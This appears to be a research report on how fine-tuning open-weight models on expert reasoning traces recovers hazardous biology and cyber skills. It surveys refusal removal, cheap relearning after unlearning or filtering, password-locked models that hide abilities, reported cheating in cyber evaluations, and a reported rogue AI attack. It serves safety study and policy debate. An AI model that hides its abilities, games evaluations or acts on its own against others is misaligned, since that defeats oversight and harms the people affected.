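# Fine-tuning on expert reasoning and the recovery of hazardous skills in language models

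## What is being trained, and how the result is measured

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn a general model into a specialist, such as a tax assistant or a coding assistant for one firm's software. It can also be used in virology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity, where a good researcher's skills overlap with an attacker's. From 2024 to 2026, researchers in companies, universities and government institutes fine-tuned models in these fields on expert solutions, other models' written reasoning and specialist text, and measured how much hazardous skills increased. In some cases, a developer had earlier tried to remove those skills.

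Most of the concern is about open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model and alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company can screen requests and close accounts if it keeps the weights private, but not if people run copies on their own machines.

### How a model acquires a skill

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model, puts this stage at 23.8 trillion tokens. A model learns most of what it knows about viruses or software flaws during pretraining.

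Fine-tuning on worked examples applies the same arithmetic to far less text. Each example pairs a problem x with a solution that somebody considers good, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T. The procedure adjusts the weights to lower this sum:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Every token to which the model gave a low probability adds to the loss, so every token of the solution is a possible correction.

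A reasoning trace, meaning the written steps by which an expert or a model reaches an answer, carries more training signal than a bare answer, mainly because training corrects the model's prediction at every token. Learning which of four equally likely letters answers a multiple-choice question conveys at most two bits of information. A 400-token trace that ends in the same letter provides 400 predictions to correct, some of them at points where a novice goes wrong, such as which explanation to check first. The letter alone could also come from a lucky guess or a bad argument, and the trace rules out most of these. A model trained on traces also tends to write out its own steps. Each step becomes input to the next, so the model can split one long inference into several short ones.

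The token count is only a crude guide to how much a trace teaches, because much of any trace is connective wording that the model would have predicted anyway and learns almost nothing from. If a fluent trace contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake too.

Reinforcement learning does not need worked solutions. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts for Beam over four weeks. The method suits tasks with a checkable result, like code that either runs or fails. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it struggles to get started on tasks the model never completes, because there are no successes to reinforce. This is one reason developers often fine-tune on worked examples first.

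Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. When those outputs are reasoning traces, distillation is fine-tuning on worked examples written by a model instead of an expert, and these cost much less than examples written by a virologist. Developers also distill from their own models. Reflection AI trained separate specialist teachers, including one for safety, and used distillation to merge them into a single model.

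### Three changes that look alike from outside

A headline that a fine-tuned model "can now" do something dangerous may mean that the model has stopped refusing, regained an ability its developer had suppressed, or gained an ability it never had. These possibilities correspond to the kinds of safeguards developers build. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and others, sorts safeguards for open-weight models by whether they limit access to an existing ability, remove it after pretraining, or prevent it from forming.

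Training a model to refuse certain requests limits access to its knowledge without removing it. If the model stops refusing, it becomes more useful to a bad actor without having learned anything new. Refusal rates can also change during ordinary training, without any tampering. Reflection AI found that its safety teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent, in relative terms, during reinforcement learning, then fell by 4.4 percent during the distillation that followed. Over the same two stages, compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5 percent and then rose by 9.9 percent.

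Suppressed abilities are mostly the result of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. An unlearned model typically still answers hazardous questions, but badly. If further training brings the knowledge back, researchers call this relearning. When an ability returns quickly, unlearning may have only blocked access to the knowledge instead of removing it. In that case, the later training was a form of elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model has but does not show by default.

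A model can also lack an ability from the start, either because it is too small or too weak or because its developer used pretraining data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the data on which a model is first trained. The University of Oxford (2025) described a project in which researchers trained models from scratch on filtered text and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. Fine-tuning a filtered model has to teach it the missing material, which should take more data and effort than ending refusals does. This is why researchers compare safeguards by their tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computing and expertise it takes to undo a safeguard built into a model's weights.

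Researchers need comparison models to tell these changes apart, and many studies lack them. Maiwald and colleagues point to earlier work on Evo 2, a genome model. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on viral genomes, and some of its abilities improved. But nobody had trained a version on unfiltered data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lost ability came back.

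OpenAI ran a cleaner comparison before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two versions of the model, one that no longer refused and another that was also trained on biology or security tasks. It attributes the improvement in biology partly to the removal of refusals and partly to greater ability. The original model had never refused the security tasks, so removing refusals could not explain any gain there.

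### What the tests contain

Researchers test for dangerous abilities indirectly, using safer substitutes called proxy tests, because they cannot ask a model to help with a real attack and see whether the attack works. Three kinds of proxy test recur throughout the evidence.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning methods. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions deliberately cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself.

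To check whether a test of neighbouring knowledge is a fair stand-in for a test of hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues compared two models' scores on the public WMDP questions with their scores on 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. The scores were about the same. This supports WMDP as a measure of knowledge, but knowledge is only part of what makes a model dangerous. Li and colleagues think a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. Many of the biology questions also come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' pretraining data, so a model can answer some of them from memory alone.

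Li and colleagues record the model's answer as whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. A model scored this way cannot refuse to answer, and one without the relevant knowledge scores near 25 percent.

The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six years) submitted more than 500 questions from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do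 next. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) contrasts WMDP, which concentrates on theory, with the virology test, which concentrates on practical problems at the bench. The commentary also reports that OpenAI's o1 scored around 87 percent on WMDP, against 60 percent for human experts. Scores that high leave little room to measure further gains. The virology test has more room, since specialists average only about 22 percent on questions chosen to match their expertise.

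Virology scores from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers have used different versions of the test. The July 2026 release has 279 questions. Reflection AI ran only the 107 that need no image, in a format where the model must pick out the correct statements from a list of four to ten. A model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. Four statements allow 15 possible non-empty sets and ten allow 1,023, so guessing rarely succeeds. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

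The standard cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* sorts its exercises into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. It reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced a year later, succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks. AISI adds that even these tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can chain dozens of steps across several machines.

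Using flags to measure ability creates other problems. Solutions to old competition tasks circulate online, so a model with web access can look up the answers. Wallace and colleagues blocked the sites that carried them. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that raising the limit on how much computing a model may use per task changes the measured ability, so a before-and-after comparison is worth little unless both tests use the same limit.

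When a model attempts a task repeatedly, the number of tries also affects the measured result. On one set of ten computer-based biology problems, Reflection AI's Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts (82 percent) but solved every problem at least once (100 percent).

None of these tests includes a human user, so they do not measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it.

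### Gap recovered

Raw scores from such different tests are hard to compare, so this report converts them, where the data allow, into a share:

gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

Suppose a model scores 30 before fine-tuning and 46 afterwards, and a reference model scores 70. Fine-tuning closed 16 of the 40 points between the model's original score and the reference score, so the gap recovered is 40 percent.

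What that percentage means depends on the reference model. In a study of relearning, the natural reference is the same model before unlearning, so full recovery means that the safeguard has failed completely. In a study of distillation, the natural reference is the teacher, and full recovery means that the student now matches it, which is alarming only if the teacher was good at something dangerous.

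The measure closely resembles "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study what happens when a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Their measure starts from the supervisor's score, while the formula above starts from the student's own earlier score. If a supervisor that scores 38 had trained the model in the example, their version would give 8 ÷ 32, or 25 percent, for the same run. The meaning of "recovered" also varies. Maiwald and colleagues use the word only when a filtered model matches its unfiltered counterpart, so by their standard a model that scores 46 has not recovered.

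Refusals distort the figure more than either of these differences does. If the model in the example could have scored 30 before training but refused to answer, and the test counted refusals as wrong answers, its recorded starting score would be lower and the same training would appear to achieve more.

| Invented case | Start | After | Reference | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers every question | 30 | 46 | 70 | 40% |
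| Model at first refuses half the questions | 15 | 46 | 70 | 56% |
| Model at first refuses everything | 0 | 46 | 70 | 66% |
| Model at first refuses everything, and training only ends the refusals | 0 | 30 | 70 | 43% |

The last row is troubling because training that taught the model nothing scores higher than training that added 16 points of real skill to a model that already answered the questions before training.

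A model's starting score can be zero. On one of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while their approximate baseline for human experts was 20 percent. The remedy is to start from a model that no longer refuses, such as their separate non-refusing version.

Some evaluators leave refusals out when they report accuracy, which helps to a limited extent. On a test of advanced biology, Beam scored 37.9 percent overall and 39.8 percent on the questions it did not refuse. Reflection AI cautions that different models may refuse different questions, so leaving out refusals can mean comparing models on different sets of questions.

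The reference model can also refuse questions, which lowers its score. If the reference in the example declined one question in seven, its score would drop from 70 to 60, and the gap recovered would rise from 40 to 53 percent even though the model under study had not changed.

Small gaps require careful interpretation even when no model refuses to answer. On a test of 107 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about five points. If a model scores 60 percent before training and the reference score is 64 percent, two more correct answers after training would count as recovering nearly half the gap.

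## Three views of what the evidence shows

Researchers draw different practical lessons from the evidence. Some conclude that nobody can protect a model once its weights are public, so someone must control who gets the models or the hazardous data. Others recommend filtering pretraining data, because it is much harder to turn a model into an expert on something it never learned. Still others ask how much a particular release adds to what people can already do, and in the cases they have tested, it added a little. All three positions involve some guesswork, because *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as still unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will be and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

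### Control access to models and data

The case for control starts from the fact that a developer cannot recall a model or protect it from alteration once people have downloaded it. Zhang (2026) stresses this point in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, raised the same problem when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI added that this makes no difference to people who host the model themselves, because they can get around its safeguards.

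Undoing safeguards is also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights) restored abilities that refusal training or unlearning had suppressed. They then tested filtering, which they consider the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, on protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of prose. Leaving viral proteins out of pretraining made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored their performance for less than $80 of computing. The researchers estimate that reversing the filtering of a mid-sized general language model would cost less than $100.

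One view is that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release for models, in which developers open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety justify. Z.ai took a small step in this direction in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Such a delay gives defenders a little time, but anyone can remove the controls after the release.

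Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that data may be easier to restrict than computing power or coding skill, partly because those are now widely available, while biological data is relatively expensive and takes expertise to produce. They would leave the vast majority of biological data open and control a narrow class of newly created data on dangerous pathogens. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this idea. Their models needed data from a family of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins, and did not readily pick up the skill from other families. However, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both papers, so the support is not independent.

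The 80-dollar figure is also weaker evidence for data controls than it seems. It leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which was low because they were already public. Controls on newly created data would not have stopped this experiment, since they could only help with data nobody has published yet. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme assumes a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the corresponding ability. Several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the strictest controls would cover. If models can generalise that well from ordinary data, the scheme would need revision.

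### Keep the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, agree that safeguards added after pretraining are easy to remove because later training rarely erases a model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them. Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, that later training mostly makes them usable, and that they are extremely hard to remove after pretraining.

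If this is right, the time to act is before the ability forms, so that there is nothing under the wrapper to revive.

Both teams tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, and their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the case for filtering much bigger models depends on extrapolating this trend.

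O'Brien and colleagues concede much of the point about cost. They say that the amount of fine-tuning their models withstood is not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They reply that data may be the real bottleneck. They fine-tuned on an existing research collection from the makers of WMDP, who had reported spending more than 200,000 dollars on their datasets and tests. Somebody starting without such a collection might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and genuinely hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. But their reply depends on good data being both necessary and hard to get, and they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the results of training on it, which is a big gap in the argument.

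Filtering has another advantage that does not depend on the resources an attack requires. Organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless training quickly weakened one of the leading post-training safeguards, while the filtered models showed no more hazardous knowledge than before. So filtering should at least withstand fine-tuning by customers who mean no harm.

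O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to go along with harmful requests. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies or that the model finds with a search tool. They argue that a model with a search tool adds little, since a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model can also help people understand what they find.

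They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. But AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

### Measure what a release adds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as how much its release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk with the model in circulation. If an equally capable model is already available to download, a new one can have a high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk.

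Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for analysing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) breaks into six steps. An analyst specifies the threat and assesses both the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research up to 2024 was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, and that earlier researchers had often disagreed because they had worked on different steps with different assumptions.

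The same thing can happen in arguments about filtering. The price of undoing a safeguard does not measure how much more harm a person could do afterwards. Maiwald and colleagues say explicitly that they measured ability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

People who favour this approach also consider what would be lost by restricting models. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits for innovation, competition, transparency and the distribution of power, and there can be security benefits too. Fortune (2026) reports that when a rogue OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on the American model it tried first made that model useless for the job.

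OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most developed example of the approach. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are released. They assumed that the safeguards would fail and that an attacker would have strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, enough to train the model much further but not to build one like it from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective methods. The resulting models scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology they were at best marginally ahead of the open-weight models already available. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Wallace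 and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated the rivals and overstated what gpt-oss added. However, they caution that their training data was small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. A model could also add risk in ways that scores do not capture, for example by being easier to fine-tune or by making fewer things up.

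The answer also depends on what counts as already available. Zhang notes that comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically measure models against baselines. Closed models are hard to classify. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. An attacker has much less access to an ability behind that many refusals than to the same ability in a downloaded model.

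In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the open-weight model with a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from a closed model. This high baseline makes releasing the model look less risky, so their comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence than their comparison with o3.

### Why small additions can add up

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone. They write that a series of open-weight releases could gradually push the frontier to high or critical levels, even if no single release is a clear jump, so they recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one.

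The arithmetic is simple. Let R₀ be the risk before a series of releases and R_k the risk after release number k. The marginal risk of that release is R_k − R_k₋₁. Adding up all n marginal risks cancels everything in between:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_n − R_n₋₁) = R_n − R₀

Suppose the best freely available model scores 30 on some test, and experts agree that a score of 60 would be dangerous. Ten developers then release models one after another, each scoring three points more than the last. If the test has a standard error of five points, every developer can honestly report a gain within the margin of error. The tenth model scores 60, yet a rule based only on marginal risk would have allowed all ten releases.

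The real baseline has risen considerably since OpenAI's study. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated the cyber capabilities of every model they had evaluated meaningfully below High. By mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and CAISI (2026) made the same comparison for cyber capabilities overall. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that OpenAI's president expected the next open-weight release, apparently GLM-5.3, to significantly accelerate the threat.

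OpenAI's finding of a small marginal risk therefore applies to gpt-oss and competing models in the summer of 2025. A developer who repeated the comparison in late 2026 could find an equally small marginal risk for a much more dangerous model.

### Where the positions fit together

Many of these researchers would accept large parts of each other's arguments. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and still assumed in its study that an attacker would retrain the model. AISI staff worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study that found filtering takes few resources to undo. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be what limits an attacker, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling it.

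Filtering and data controls depend on each other. Filtering is a weak obstacle if anyone can freely download the missing material, and restricting that material does little good if released models have already learned it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that adequate control of the data needed for hostile fine-tuning would lessen concerns about releasing models openly. People who want open models could therefore support data controls as a condition of keeping models open.

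The arguments for filtering and for judging models by marginal risk are harder to reconcile. If attackers can already download a comparable unfiltered model, filtering a new one reduces marginal risk very little, and every developer can reason the same way. Considering absolute risk gives them all a reason to filter, but the benefit still depends on most of them doing it.

### The questions in dispute

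The most basic disagreement is about whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or brings out one that the model already had. If it mostly brings skills out, filtering should work well, because a filtered model would have little skill for a small dataset to bring out. If a modest number of expert solutions can teach the skill from scratch, filtering achieves less and controlling who has those solutions matters more. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their improvement in biology to ending refusals and to web browsing, which suggests that little of it came from new skill.

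Researchers also disagree about how durable removal is. The figure of 80 dollars covers computing and the figure of tens of thousands of dollars covers data, so the two don't really conflict, but they give opposite impressions of how much protection filtering offers. The evidence on model size is also mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less.

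Distillation could undermine both filtering and data controls, because a student model might learn from a teacher model's answers what its developer had kept out of the pretraining data. Fortune reports an allegation by Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. Even if true, the allegation does not establish that Kimi K3 gained any hazardous skill from Fable 5. If such skills do transfer through distillation, releasing a closed model also adds to what open-weight models can do, and a marginal-risk analysis would have to include that effect.

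Finally, all three views rely on proxy tests, and it is unclear how much a change in score changes the danger. If high scores overstate what a person could do with a model, strict controls would sacrifice real benefits for little safety. If low scores understate it, a release justified by those scores could be dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

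## Does a small training set teach a skill or bring out one already there?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics, coding and web browsing, where researchers can publish their training examples and refusals rarely distort the scores. How far this evidence applies to biology or security depends on how much knowledge of those fields a model already contains.

Bringing out a skill is hard to separate from teaching one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. Such a prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Training examples can also either bring out an ability or supply it. A hundred worked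 translations might only show a model what kind of answer to give, or they might contain most of the vocabulary in the test. Many training sets probably do some of both.

### From LIMA to LIMO

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the elicitation view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, then asked crowd workers to compare its responses with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. The workers rated its response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of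 the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

The prompts asked for help with tasks such as advice and travel plans, and the workers chose the answer they preferred. Their choices are good evidence about tone and layout but weak evidence about hard reasoning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used standardised tests instead and found that reasoning kept improving significantly as they added examples. Suitable training also made models much better at absorbing new knowledge and using it to answer multi-step questions. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

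In early 2025 two teams applied the same idea to difficult mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. A few days later Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reported results from training on 817 examples. Both teams tested their models on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, MATH, a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The table gives their scores in percent, along with those of a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model.

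| Model | Training examples | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before s1 training | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, allowed to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The large AIME gain for s1 rests on only 30 problems, of which the model solved 15, up from 8 before fine-tuning. Its teacher scored 60 percent, so s1 closed 70 percent of the gap between the original model and the teacher, but only 51 percent of the gap to DeepSeek's model. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that model. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples gained them little over the chosen 1,000, so the quantity of data alone may not explain DeepSeek's lead. DeepSeek also used a different teacher.

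Two details of s1 fit the elicitation view well. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the training solutions correct, yet the student improved a great deal, which would be surprising if it were mainly learning mathematical content from them. Letting the trained model reason for longer raised its AIME score by another two problems without any change to its weights. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on s1, concludes that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because some of the score the model reached after training on a thousand examples could still reflect new skill.

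Ye and colleagues make a more careful claim. They hypothesize that a few examples are enough only if the model already has thorough knowledge of the field from pretraining and the examples show clearly how to use it. Recent models easily meet the first condition in mathematics. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as much text as Llama 2 had seen on all subjects. To test the condition, they also trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, and it scored far lower on AIME and MATH. This supports their hypothesis, but the older model had seen some mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model lacks a field's facts altogether.

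Building the set of 817 examples also took more work than its size suggests. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of candidate problems and used several capable models to narrow them down. That work matters when estimating how much effort a comparable set would take in a field with few public problems.

### How much information the examples add

Part of the dispute came from the word "superficial", which nobody had defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure based on the length of computer programs:

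C(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it can use the model's weights

The program's length includes any training data, prompt or weight changes it needs, in compressed form, but not the original weights. If a very short program is enough, the model must already have contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs and reported the shortest they found, though shorter ones may exist.

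On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a few sentences of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. At such short lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts with a few worked examples, which do not train the model. A low score before training is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

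The best scores required longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the largest model's score to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs could not improve substantially on that. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, so a short program could not supply most of the information needed for its best score.

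Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer two criticisms. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that continued improvement doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a short program may be enough to reach 70 percent on a task even if reaching 90 percent takes a much longer one. The second criticism comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which separated out the changes that a simple adjustment to a model's final layer could reproduce. These changes explained much of the effect of alignment training but fell short on tests of mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that adjusting only the final layer produced neither short programs nor high scores, so the shortfall may reflect a poor method of bringing out knowledge.

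Both replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They also suggest applying their measure to open-weight releases, by asking how much a model shortens the shortest program for a dangerous task. This would quantify part of what a release adds, but it would require estimating the length of the shortest program without the model, which they say is difficult.

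### Models trained to hide an ability

In s1 and LIMO, nobody knew exactly what the model could do before fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

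On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the lost performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On a broad multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because single-letter answers give the model less to learn from and are easier to memorise.

Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. This is stronger evidence of elicitation than the small number of examples, because a model can't learn geometry from a few algebra solutions. Other studies could also test topics that the examples didn't cover. If training improves performance on them, the model probably knew something about those topics already.

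Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model usually ended up better than that weaker model but below its own hidden level, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. An evaluator with mediocre examples could therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability when the ability is only hidden.

The locks were artificial, and some were probably easy to break. Even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery may come from further training of any kind disrupting the lock. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still a small amount. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that they trained the strong behaviour deliberately, which may have made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden skill.

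The experiment shows that a hidden ability can return after a few examples, but it doesn't follow that any ability which appears after a few examples must have been hidden. People sometimes make that inference about s1. The same problem applies to studies of relearning.

### What the reasoning trace adds

If training mostly brings out existing skill, it is unclear why the examples would need to include reasoning. Two studies from 2026 compared training on examples with and without reasoning.

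Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a nine-billion-parameter student model to carry out tasks on websites, such as finding an order in a shop's records. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, supplied 2,322 successful attempts, each with actions and written reasoning. On 381 new tasks, the student's success rate rose from 31.0 to 41.5 percent. Training on the same actions without the reasoning raised it only to 33.6 percent. The teacher scored 51.2 percent, so training with the reasoning closed 52 percent of the initial gap between student and teacher, compared with 13 percent without it.

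The small gain from actions alone amounts to about ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The traces made a difference of about 30 tasks, which is harder to dismiss as chance. When Lù and Reddy cut the traces short, the score was 31.0 percent with moderate cuts and 26.8 percent with severe ones, worse than leaving the reasoning out. Extra text evidently helps only if it forms a complete argument.

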